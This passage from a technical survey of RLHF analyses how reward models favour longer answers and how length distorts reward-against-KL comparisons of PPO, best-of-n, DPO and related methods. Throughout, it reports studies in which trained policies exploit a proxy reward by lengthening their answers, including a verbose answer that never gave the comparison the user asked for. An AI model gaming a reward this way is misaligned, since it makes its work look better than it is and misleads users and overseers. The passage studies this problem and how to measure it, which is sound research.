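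To find how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after PPO into bands 20 tokens wide. They measured the gain in mean reward within each band and averaged these gains, weighting each band by its number of answers. The rest of the gain came from the shift towards longer answers, which accounted for 98% of the total gain on WebGPT.

The 98% figure is an upper limit on length exploitation and may be well above the real amount, because the method counts anything that comes with length, including useful detail, as an effect of length. Few WebGPT answers after PPO were as short as the original ones, so there was also little to compare at equal length. The run with the stronger KL penalty had more overlap, and 15% of its gain came at equal length. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the 256-token limit, which left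 less room for a gain through length.

In a second experiment they removed the learned reward model altogether. The reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The resulting policies did about as well against the starting model as the policies trained on learned rewards, as the bottom two rows of the table show.

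The judge did not choose answers by length alone, at least on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the answers from length-only PPO averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD the longest-of-eight answers were also longer than those from length-only PPO but won less often, 52% against 64%.

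Length-only PPO also did worse on WebGPT and RLCD without its KL penalty. Its win rates fell to 53% and 51%, even though its answers grew longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding has a high KL from the starting model, so the penalty steers training towards longer, more descriptive answers. This fits the earlier observation that a policy can lengthen its answers with little KL by shifting towards kinds of answer that the reference model would have made long anyway. Some of the gain attributed to length was therefore probably a gain in quality.

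### Attempts to stop the lengthening

A stronger KL penalty, which should keep answers closer in length to the reference model's, substantially shortened them in only one of three settings tested by Singhal and colleagues. When they tripled $\beta$ to 0.12, mean length fell from 230 tokens to 120 on WebGPT, but only from 257 to 250 on Stack, and it rose from 94 to 97 on RLCD. Proxy reward fell in all three settings, and the judge preferred standard PPO's answers in 55% to 57% of comparisons. Higher values of $\beta$ interfered with training.

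Subtracting a length penalty from the reward during PPO often prevented the reward from rising at all, as did skipping updates on long answers. In runs where the reward did rise, answers still ended up longer than the starting model's.

Changing the reward model had more varied effects. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that, for each length difference, the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the judge preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing left the correlation at 0.62.

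These results support their conclusion that the reward model, not PPO, was the main cause. A test with a reward model for harmlessness also supports it. That model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because refusals are short, and PPO against it didn't lengthen the answers. DPO lengthened answers in all three settings.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) independently found the same bias, but their results suggest that a reward model's correlation with length is a poor guide to how much longer answers will get. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models, each with its own reward model. The reward model with the strongest rank correlation between score and length (0.39) lengthened answers by 2%, while the one with the weakest (0.18) lengthened them by 34%. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that other factors matter,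 such as the length of the starting answers. In a separate summarization experiment, PPO without a KL penalty wrote summaries more than four times as long as PPO with $\beta = 0.05$. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

### Length bias in reward models since 2025

Newer and larger reward models still have the bias. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. Both were 81% accurate on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. On pairs where people had preferred the shorter one, the Qwen model was 57% accurate and the Gemma model 48%, slightly below chance. This gap isn't visible in overall accuracy because people preferred the longer answer in most pairs.

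*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models. They were 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from the Skywork series. Singhal and colleagues measured higher correlations, but the results aren't directly comparable because they calculated theirs across a single model's answers to the same prompt, whereas the benchmark mixes answers from many sources.

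*PIKA* (2025) probably provides the best evidence that the problem can be mild. A reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between reward and length was 0.31. The model chose the longest answer on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. It therefore still favoured length, but other features decided most of its choices.

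The length of the answers there, around 1,300 tokens, may be part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to reward as a function of length. It rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases declined slightly. If that shape is common, a policy whose answers are already long gains less reward by lengthening them.

Length bias can also appear when the reward does not come from a model trained on preferences. Some recent training uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria met by including something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, and answers grew longer in training. Criteria met by leaving something out showed no such correlation with length.

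### Response length in recent training runs

In several recent runs, answers grew about as long as the token limit allowed. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several variants of PPO and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The mean length approached this limit without a KL penalty, while PPO with the penalty produced shorter answers.

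Averaging the scores of four reward models and subtracting a penalty for disagreement also produced answers that approached the length limit. Using the lowest of the four scores kept answers shorter. A penalty for disagreement helps only if the reward models disagree, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to all favour length.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO against a reward model doubled its mean answer length on a set of hard chat prompts, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. So lengthening doesn't always level off once answers are long. A variant that rescales the reward within each group of answers kept the mean at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain comparable to GRPO's or better. Most of GRPO's 1,172 extra tokens were evidently unnecessary for that gain. If each extra token added only 0.005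 nats, together they would raise the KL by about 6 nats.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists excessive verbosity as one of three recurring kinds of reward hacking in plain PPO. In one example, a user asked how Caribbean travel compares with Las Vegas in price, and the trained model wrote at length about the Caribbean without giving a comparison.

However, a reward model that favours length can keep answers long without making them longer. When Kim and colleagues ran PPO against a reward model that clearly favoured length, the average answer length stayed within 1% of its starting value. The starting model had already learned to write long answers in supervised fine-tuning. With two reward models retrained to ignore length, the average fell by almost half and the resulting policies had higher win rates.

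The training algorithm can also lengthen responses. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that PPO often averages its loss over the tokens of a response. If a wrong answer earns a negative reward at its last token, spreading the resulting loss over more tokens makes the average smaller, so training favours longer wrong answers. When the reward is positive, it favours shorter responses. Two algorithms trained against the same reward model can therefore change length by different amounts, and this difference affects a matched-KL comparison between them.

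### The effect on a reward-against-KL curve

A simple model shows how much of a reward-KL curve could be due to length. Suppose that the rewards and lengths of the reference model's answers to a prompt are jointly normal, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $s$ and correlation $\rho$. The best possible policy with a KL of $K$ nats then reaches the bound from the first section, a reward gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Its mean length also rises by $\rho s \sqrt{2K}$, even though it is optimized only for reward.

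Now suppose that a policy is trained on length alone and spends the same $K$ nats as efficiently as possible. Its mean length rises by $s\sqrt{2K}$, and because reward is correlated with length, its reward rises by

$$\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

This is the same square-root curve at a fraction $\rho$ of the height. With the correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT, a policy that optimized only length would reach 72% of the highest proxy reward attainable at each KL. A smoothly rising proxy-reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a method has improved the content of its answers.

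The model also predicts that the best policy would keep a share $1 - \rho^2$ of its gain at equal length, which is 48% for WebGPT, 70% for Stack and 55% for RLCD. The measured shares were lower, at 2%, 53% and 27%. PPO seems to have relied on length more than the best policy would have, perhaps because length is easier to learn than content. But the gap could also come from the token limits, the small overlap between length bands or the assumption of normality.

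Lengthening responses moves a checkpoint up and to the right on a plot of reward against KL, at a slope that depends on where in the response the policy drifts. Suppose a training run has two checkpoints, with invented numbers. The first averages 200 tokens per response and drifts by 0.04 nats per token, so its KL is 8 nats, and its reward is 1.0. The second averages 300 tokens and drifts by 0.05 nats per token, so its KL is 15 nats, and its reward is 2.0. If the reward model gives 0.6 points for the extra 100 tokens, then with the same drift per token but no lengthening, the second checkpoint would have had a KL of 10 nats and a reward of 1.4. The length change therefore accounts for 5 of the 7 nats and 0.6 of the 1.0 points between the checkpoints, and it reduces the slope of the curve from 0.20 to 0.14 points per nat.

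The result would be reversed if all the drift were in the opening of the answer. For example, if the drift in the opening rises from 8 to 10 nats and the lengthening adds only 0.5 nats, the slope is $1.0/2.5 = 0.40$ points per nat, twice what it would be without the lengthening.

Varying $\beta$ to draw the curve does not avoid these distortions, because $\beta$ can change length too. On WebGPT, the runs with $\beta = 0.04$ and $\beta = 0.12$ would be two points on one curve, but responses from one are nearly twice as long as those from the other. On Stack and RLCD, mean length barely differed between the two values while the proxy reward still fell, so mean length can't explain much of the drop. The length effect has to be measured for each dataset.

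Length's contribution to reward can also vary along a single curve. Once answers reach the generation limit, as in the unpenalized PPO runs of Dai and colleagues, they can't get longer, so any further rise in reward must come from other changes. KL doesn't always rise steadily during training. Singhal and colleagues observed that it usually fell in the second half of their runs, as the penalty pulled the policy back towards the starting model. A curve drawn from the checkpoints of such a run would turn back towards lower KL, and two checkpoints with equal KL could produce answers of quite different lengths.

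Dai and colleagues' method penalizes tokens that are very unlikely under the reward model's training data. They report that it avoids over-optimization at larger KL distances than PPO with a KL penalty does. It also produced longer answers than strictly penalized PPO, so part of its larger KL may come from the extra tokens. The gold reward improved as well, which length could explain only if the gold model also favours longer answers.

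### Measuring how much of the slope is length

Papers should at least report the mean response length for each point on the curve. Singhal and colleagues plotted KL over training, but their tables give length and reward without the final KL, so readers can't place their policies on a plot of reward against KL.

On the vertical axis, the comparison within length bands estimates how much reward a policy gains at equal length. It works only if the policy and the reference model both produce enough answers in the same bands. For the horizontal axis, one can record the mean next-token KL at each position and add it up using the reference model's share of responses that reach that position, instead of the policy's:

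$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P_{\text{ref}}(T \ge t)\,\bar{k}_t.$$

In the first invented example, this gives 10 nats for the second checkpoint, and length contributes the other 5. The estimate is imperfect because $\bar{k}_t$ still comes from prefixes generated by the policy, and long answers may begin differently from short ones.

A more direct test is to train a control policy with the same algorithm and starting model but with length as its only reward, then score its answers with the proxy reward model. Plotting these scores against KL shows how much proxy reward the algorithm can obtain at each KL from length alone. If the main method's curve is barely higher than the control's, most of its slope could be a length effect. Scoring both policies with a gold reward that does not favour length would help distinguish useful lengthening from length exploitation, since only useful lengthening should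 raise the gold score. Running the control at several values of $\beta$ would take about as much compute as the original sweep, although it needs no reward model during training.

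## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning at the same KL

The KL of a trained policy is a sum over tokens, so longer responses usually raise it. For best-of-n sampling, researchers instead compute KL from $n$, the number of responses drawn for each prompt, regardless of their length. Many plots of reward against KL still put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same axis, where best-of-n often looks far more efficient.

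### The KL of picking one response out of n

Suppose a procedure draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns one of them, chosen by any rule. It can return a particular response only if at least one draw produced it, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times the response's probability under the reference model. For every response, the log-ratio of the procedure's probability to the reference model's is therefore at most $\ln n$, and so the KL is also at most $\ln n$, regardless of response length.

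For best-of-n the value is a little lower. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's responses that have a lower proxy reward. If no single response is very probable, the ranks of the reference model's responses spread evenly over this interval. All $n$ draws rank below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the highest rank has density $nu^{n-1}$, whereas the rank of a single draw has density 1. Best-of-n chooses by rank alone, so the KL between these two densities is the KL of the whole policy:

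$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ under the new density. Best-of-5 has a KL of $1.61 - 0.80 = 0.81$ nats, and once $n$ is large, each doubling of $n$ adds about 0.69 nats.

This is consistent with the chain rule. The next-token terms still add up to the same total, so their average is smaller when responses are longer. Best-of-5 has a KL of 0.81 nats, which averages 0.008 nats per token over 100-token answers and 0.0008 over 1,000-token answers.

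The KL of similar selection rules doesn't depend on length either. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse a procedure that draws responses until one reaches a reward threshold. If a share $w$ of the reference model's responses reach it, the KL is exactly $\ln(1/w)$. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ candidates at random with probabilities that rise with their reward. By the argument above, its KL can't exceed $\ln n$ either.

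### When the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation fails when the same response is likely to turn up more than once among the $n$ draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ is in general an upper bound on the KL, although much of the literature had used it as the exact value. In their simplest example, the reference model has two equally likely answers, so the KL can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and grows without bound as $n$ increases.

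The KL has a ceiling of this kind for any prompt. As $n$ grows, best-of-n converges to the response with the highest reward, and its KL approaches $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for that response. If the reference model gives it a probability of 0.001, the KL never exceeds 6.9 nats. Length affects the ceiling indirectly, through this probability. A long response usually has a tiny probability and therefore a very high ceiling, but the ceiling can be low for a response of two or three words.

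Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula overstates the KL by at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two draws are identical. For best-of-5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of identical draws, the error is at most 0.04 nats. For best-of-1,000, the multiplier is about two million, so the guarantee is useful only if identical draws are extremely rare. When they tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was a loose upper bound even at $n \approx 20$ for prompts with little variety in their answers, such as a request for the capital of France. They saw similar trends when the reward was brevity, so that best-of-n returned the shortest answer.

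An overstated KL moves best-of-n to the right on a plot, which makes it look less efficient than it is. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves based on the formula are therefore conservative. For answers of a paragraph or more and moderate $n$, the correction is probably too small to matter.

### Choosing by length, and drifting at every token

Best-of-n can make answers much longer with very little KL. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 80, and the reward is simply length. The longest of five answers is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-5 adds about 93 tokens at a KL of 0.81 nats. Under the same assumptions, no policy with that KL could add more than 102 tokens. Best-of-5 doesn't change the distribution of content among answers of a given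 length, so all of the KL comes from the change in length.

A real reward model would lengthen answers by less. Singhal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 between reward and length on WebGPT. If the two are jointly normal with that correlation, best-of-5 adds 67 tokens.

If a trained policy diverges from the reference model by 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 10 nats, and best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 samples to match it. Seven more tokens add about as much KL as doubling $n$. At 200 tokens, the policy's KL is 20 nats, and matching it would take an $n$ of about 1.3 billion.

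The table extends both illustrations. The third column assumes that best-of-n chooses by length alone. The figure for $n = 60{,}000$ depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, which real lengths may not follow.

| $n$ | KL by the formula (nats) | Tokens added to a mean of 200 | Answer length at which 0.1 nats per token gives the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 45 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 93 | 8 |
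| 16 | 1.84 | 141 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 259 | 59 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | about 340 | 100 |

This trained policy would match the KL of best-of-16 only if its answers were 18 tokens long. With answers of normal length, its KL per token would have to be much lower for best-of-n to match its total KL with a practical number of draws.

### Selecting block by block

Blockwise best-of-$K$ lies between these two cases. It draws $K$ candidates for the next $B$ tokens, keeps the one that a value model rates highest, and continues from there until the response ends. (A value model predicts the reward of the finished response from an unfinished one.) Each block is a separate best-of-$K$ choice, so the chain rule adds up the KL of the choices. Beirami and colleagues prove that

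$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left\lceil \frac{T}{B} \right\rceil\right]\left(\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right),$$

where $T$ is the response length and the brackets round up to a whole number of blocks. If one block covers the whole response, this is the ordinary best-of-n bound. With shorter blocks the bound grows with length. For $K = 16$ and $B = 16$ it increases by 1.84 nats per block, or 0.11 per token, which is about the rate of the trained policy above.

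*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) reports a set of these bounds. Its method, RMOD, selects blocks to raise whichever of several rewards is lowest. The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness and a limit of 256 tokens per response. The table lists the bounds, and the "ratio" columns show each bound divided by $\ln K - (K-1)/K$. This ratio should equal the mean number of blocks in a response.

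| $K$ | Bound, 16-token blocks | Ratio | Bound, 256-token blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 14.8 | 0.31 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 14.8 | 1.02 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 15.0 | 1.94 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 27.73 | 15.1 | 3.02 | 1.64 |

With 16-token blocks, a response of 256 tokens has 16 blocks, so an average of about 15 means that most responses came close to the limit. The ratio hardly changes with $K$, so choosing among more candidates barely lengthened the responses. Nearly all the growth in the bound down the column for 16-token blocks comes from $K$.

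With 256-token blocks, responses average about 1.6 blocks, although none should need more than one. Son and colleagues don't explain why. One possible cause is an off-by-one count. If a response that reached the limit counted as 257 tokens, perhaps because of an added end-of-sequence token, it would need two blocks. About 60% of responses would then have reached the limit, which is consistent with the average of 15 short blocks. In that case, the correct bound for $K = 16$ would be 1.84 nats, not 3.02.

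Blockwise selection gains more reward from fewer candidates but has a higher KL bound. With 16-token blocks and $K = 4$, the lower of the two rewards averaged 0.95, with a bound of 9.4 nats. Choosing among 16 whole responses gave 0.80, with a bound of 1.84 nats after the correction. Most of the gap between the bounds arises because the blockwise method makes about 15 choices per response, and that gap would roughly double if responses were twice as long.

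These figures are upper bounds, not measured KLs. Short blocks of predictable text are quite likely to be identical, which makes the bound looser than it is for whole responses. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on RMOD's responses and estimated its KL from samples as 8.5 nats, compared with a bound of 27.7 for RMOD itself. But the fine-tuned model had a lower reward (1.00 against 1.27), so it had not fully copied RMOD, and RMOD's true KL could be anywhere up to the bound.

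### Gold reward under best-of-n and PPO

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning in 2022, using GPT-3 models. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, and the prompts were instructions for a broad range of tasks. A 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained the proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards, setting the starting policy's average to zero. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

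The proxy reward kept rising in both cases, while the gold reward rose and then usually fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ mostly sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the PPO curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt.

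Gao and colleagues chose these forms because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. However, they chose the best-of-n law using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, then tested it at larger $n$, where it predicted the gold reward up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The PPO law probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies gave smaller values of $\beta$. For PPO, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

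PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to over-optimize. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert reads the published plots as showing roughly ten times as much. At high KL, proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for both methods, so a tenfold difference in KL would mean that PPO's proxy reward rose about a third as steeply against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

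The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO at first had a lower gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, but it later reached a higher peak. This suggests that the difference on the KL plot comes more from how the two methods accumulate KL than from how they exploit the proxy. Plotting against proxy reward removes KL's sum over tokens from the horizontal axis, but length can still affect the comparison. If the proxy favours long answers, two policies can reach the same score even though one writes longer answers and the other writes better ones.

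### How much of the gap could be length

Gao and colleagues use length exploitation to illustrate how a proxy can fail outside its training data, and they mention seeing very long answers from optimized policies in other experiments with the same setup. But they don't report response lengths for the policies they compared, either in the main text or in the appendices.

The appendices list the best-of-n answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The single draw at $n = 1$ is a confused 49-word passage about mussels. At $n = 10$ the answer is "A sponge". From $n = 100$ onwards the chosen answers have 21 to 25 words and describe tornadoes, bore holes and potholes. The gold model scores the pothole answer slightly above the sponge (0.55 against 0.48), so it may share some of the proxy's preference for full sentences. One prompt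 can't establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that scores for single questions are much noisier than the averages.

Longer answers could account for part of the tenfold gap. If PPO doubled the length of its answers and the drift per token stayed the same, its KL would double, leaving a fivefold gap. In the studies described earlier, PPO made WebGPT answers 2.3 times as long, and in one summarization experiment its summaries were over four times as long without a KL penalty as with one. Lengthening might therefore explain a factor of two, or perhaps four in an extreme case. It would explain less if most of the drift occurred early in the response.

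Length could matter even if it didn't change during training. If PPO shifts the next-token distribution by a similar amount at every token, its KL grows roughly in proportion to the typical answer length, while the KL of best-of-n doesn't. The factor of ten would then be specific to the tasks in this experiment, and would be smaller for one-line answers and larger for essays. One could test this by running both methods with answers fixed at 25, 100 and 400 tokens and comparing their KLs at equal proxy reward.

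A constant multiplier can't be the whole explanation, however. If PPO's KL were always ten times that of best-of-n at the same gold reward, the quadratic law would fit both methods, with different coefficients. Gao and colleagues tried a more general form for PPO, $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, which matches the best-of-n law when $\gamma = 1$, but the best fits had small $\gamma$. So either the ratio between the two KLs changes during training, which could happen if answers get longer, or the methods differ in ways that rescaling the KL axis can't remove.

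Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to how the methods work. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with $\ln n$. Each PPO update starts from the previous policy, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so one would expect quadratic growth from steady movement in one direction and linear growth from a random walk.

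PPO can move the policy steadily and still make changes that earn no reward. It adjusts weights that affect every prompt, so an update that improves some answers can also shift the wording of others. Best-of-n chooses separately for each prompt, so its choice for one doesn't affect the answers to others. Gao and colleagues warned against comparing algorithms by KL both because of this untargeted drift and because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL. Untargeted drift adds more KL in longer responses because it recurs at every additional token.

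Their runs with a KL penalty partly support this explanation. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL (see the first section), as expected if it removes drift that the proxy doesn't reward. But the gold reward did not measurably improve, so that drift was apparently not what kept the gold reward low. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Son and colleagues' results show that the gap can be very large even when answers have almost no room to grow. They trained the same Gemma model with GRPO on the average of the two rewards and used samples to estimate its KL as 336 nats. With at most 256 tokens per response, that is at least 1.3 nats per token. The lower of its two rewards averaged 0.78. Choosing among 16 whole responses by the same average of rewards, as predicted by value models, gave 0.71 with a KL of at most 1.84 nats. Responses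 under the mildest blockwise selection, with $K = 2$, already averaged over 220 tokens, so GRPO could hardly have lengthened its answers by more than about 15%. Nearly all of the difference in KL must therefore come from much larger changes at each token. This was a single training run with an unusually high KL, so it doesn't show how large the gap typically is.

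## Experiments on preference optimization that recorded both KL and length

Many comparisons of alignment methods report KL without length, so readers can't tell how much of the KL comes from longer answers. Four studies from 2024 measured both for DPO and related methods. These methods train on a fixed set of preference pairs and don't generate answers during training, so training doesn't directly measure the policy's KL or its typical answer length. The results seem to conflict, because KL and length rose or fell together in some comparisons, while in others length changed greatly without a matching change in KL, even though KL is a sum over an answer's tokens.

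### Length-regularized DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and from TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. Park and colleagues ran DPO with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, then sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 256 held-out prompts. The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower $\beta$ gave longer answers.

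To prevent this, they subtracted $\alpha$ points of reward per token in the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation. The result is the usual loss with one more term inside the logistic function:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of $y$ in tokens. The new term changes how strongly each pair influences training. In standard DPO every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value they used for the HH length comparison, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer starts at 0.27, and one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which length can't explain the preference.

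Regularized runs with low $\beta$ produced answers about as long as runs with $\beta = 0.5$. Their win rates against the preferred answers in the data, with GPT-4 as the judge, were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. Their KL was also significantly higher. Across all the runs, Park and colleagues saw only a weak correlation between KL and length, and they concluded that length accounts for only part of a policy's KL. (The paper gives inconsistent values for several settings, including one of the low $\beta$ values and the version of GPT-4.)

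The correlation is weak partly because of which runs were included. Lowering $\beta$ in standard DPO loosens the constraint on KL and also lengthens answers, so KL and length should rise together. Raising $\alpha$ shortens answers at a fixed $\beta$. A set of runs that varies both settings will therefore show a weaker correlation than one that varies only $\beta$, and the strength of the correlation will depend on the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the set.

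The runs with equal mean response length are better evidence. Sequence-level KL is mean length times mean per-token KL, so if two policies have the same mean length but different KLs, their per-token KLs must differ. In these runs, the low-$\beta$ policies had diverged more from the reference model per token, and the judge preferred their answers.

Park and colleagues also followed two HH runs with $\beta = 0.1$, one using standard DPO and one adding a length penalty, through two epochs (full passes through the data). With standard DPO, answer length almost doubled within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked there. Length and KL then kept rising without further gain in win rate. With the length penalty, answers hardly grew, and the win rate improved throughout. The length-penalized policy finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, at less than 40% of the KL and almost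 half the length.

Most of that difference in KL could be due to length. If the regularized policy had the same KL per token as standard DPO but wrote responses half as long, its KL would be 50% of standard DPO's. Only the further drop to 40% would require a lower KL per token. A reader who saw only the win rates and KLs could therefore overestimate how efficiently the regularized loss uses KL.

### Twice the length at a similar win rate

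Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, used the same model and datasets but replaced the human labels with those of an existing reward model. The same reward model was also used to score the results, which removes one source of confusion because the training labels and the evaluation follow the same standard.

BoNBoN trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, using the best and worst of several answers sampled from the reference model for each prompt. The method is motivated by a theorem that, with the reward model as judge, best-of-n wins $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons against the reference model, and no policy with the same KL can do better by more than one percentage point. Best-of-8, for example, wins 89% of the time at a KL of 1.2 nats. By the same theory, a win rate of 85% requires only about 0.9 nats.

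Gui and colleagues compared BoNBoN with DPO and with IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin. They trained DPO and IPO on the relabelled original data and, separately, on the best and worst of eight answers from the reference model, using several values of $\beta$. They plotted win rate against estimated KL and against mean answer length. In some cases, DPO and IPO policies with win rates comparable to BoNBoN's nearly doubled answer length. Gui and colleagues report that the estimated KL did not reflect this variation in length.

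The reward model probably didn't cause the lengthening. On HH, choosing the best of eight answers by that reward hardly changed the mean length, so it can't have favoured long answers strongly. Gui and colleagues point instead to the loss, which depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. A policy can reduce this loss by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and in their experiments it tended to go to very long ones. BoNBoN adds a supervised loss on the best answer, which keeps that answer probable.

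The paper offers two reasons for the mismatch between KL and length: policies with the same KL can behave very differently, and KL may be hard to estimate from samples. Its experiments don't separate these possibilities. It gives KL values only in plots, and its account of the experiments doesn't describe the estimator. This makes the result hard to interpret, since doubling the length at constant drift per token should have doubled the KL.

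### Length regularization at different KL budgets

If the length penalty only removed wasted KL, it should raise the win rate at every KL budget. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this as part of a larger study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (which has a hinge loss). For each combination of model size and method, they used seven values of $\beta$, which gave policies with a wide range of KLs. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts.

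The win rate first rose with KL and then fell under all three losses. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, to gold reward under PPO. It also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well. The smallest model reached much higher KLs than the larger ones at the same $\beta$ and had lower win rates. IPO generally ended with lower KL than DPO or SLiC at the same $\beta$.

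Adding the length penalty to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the frontier but did not remove the decline at high KL. Rafailov and colleagues suggest it may even have worsened over-optimization. At low KL, the regularized policies had lower win rates than standard DPO, although they did better after a correction for length.

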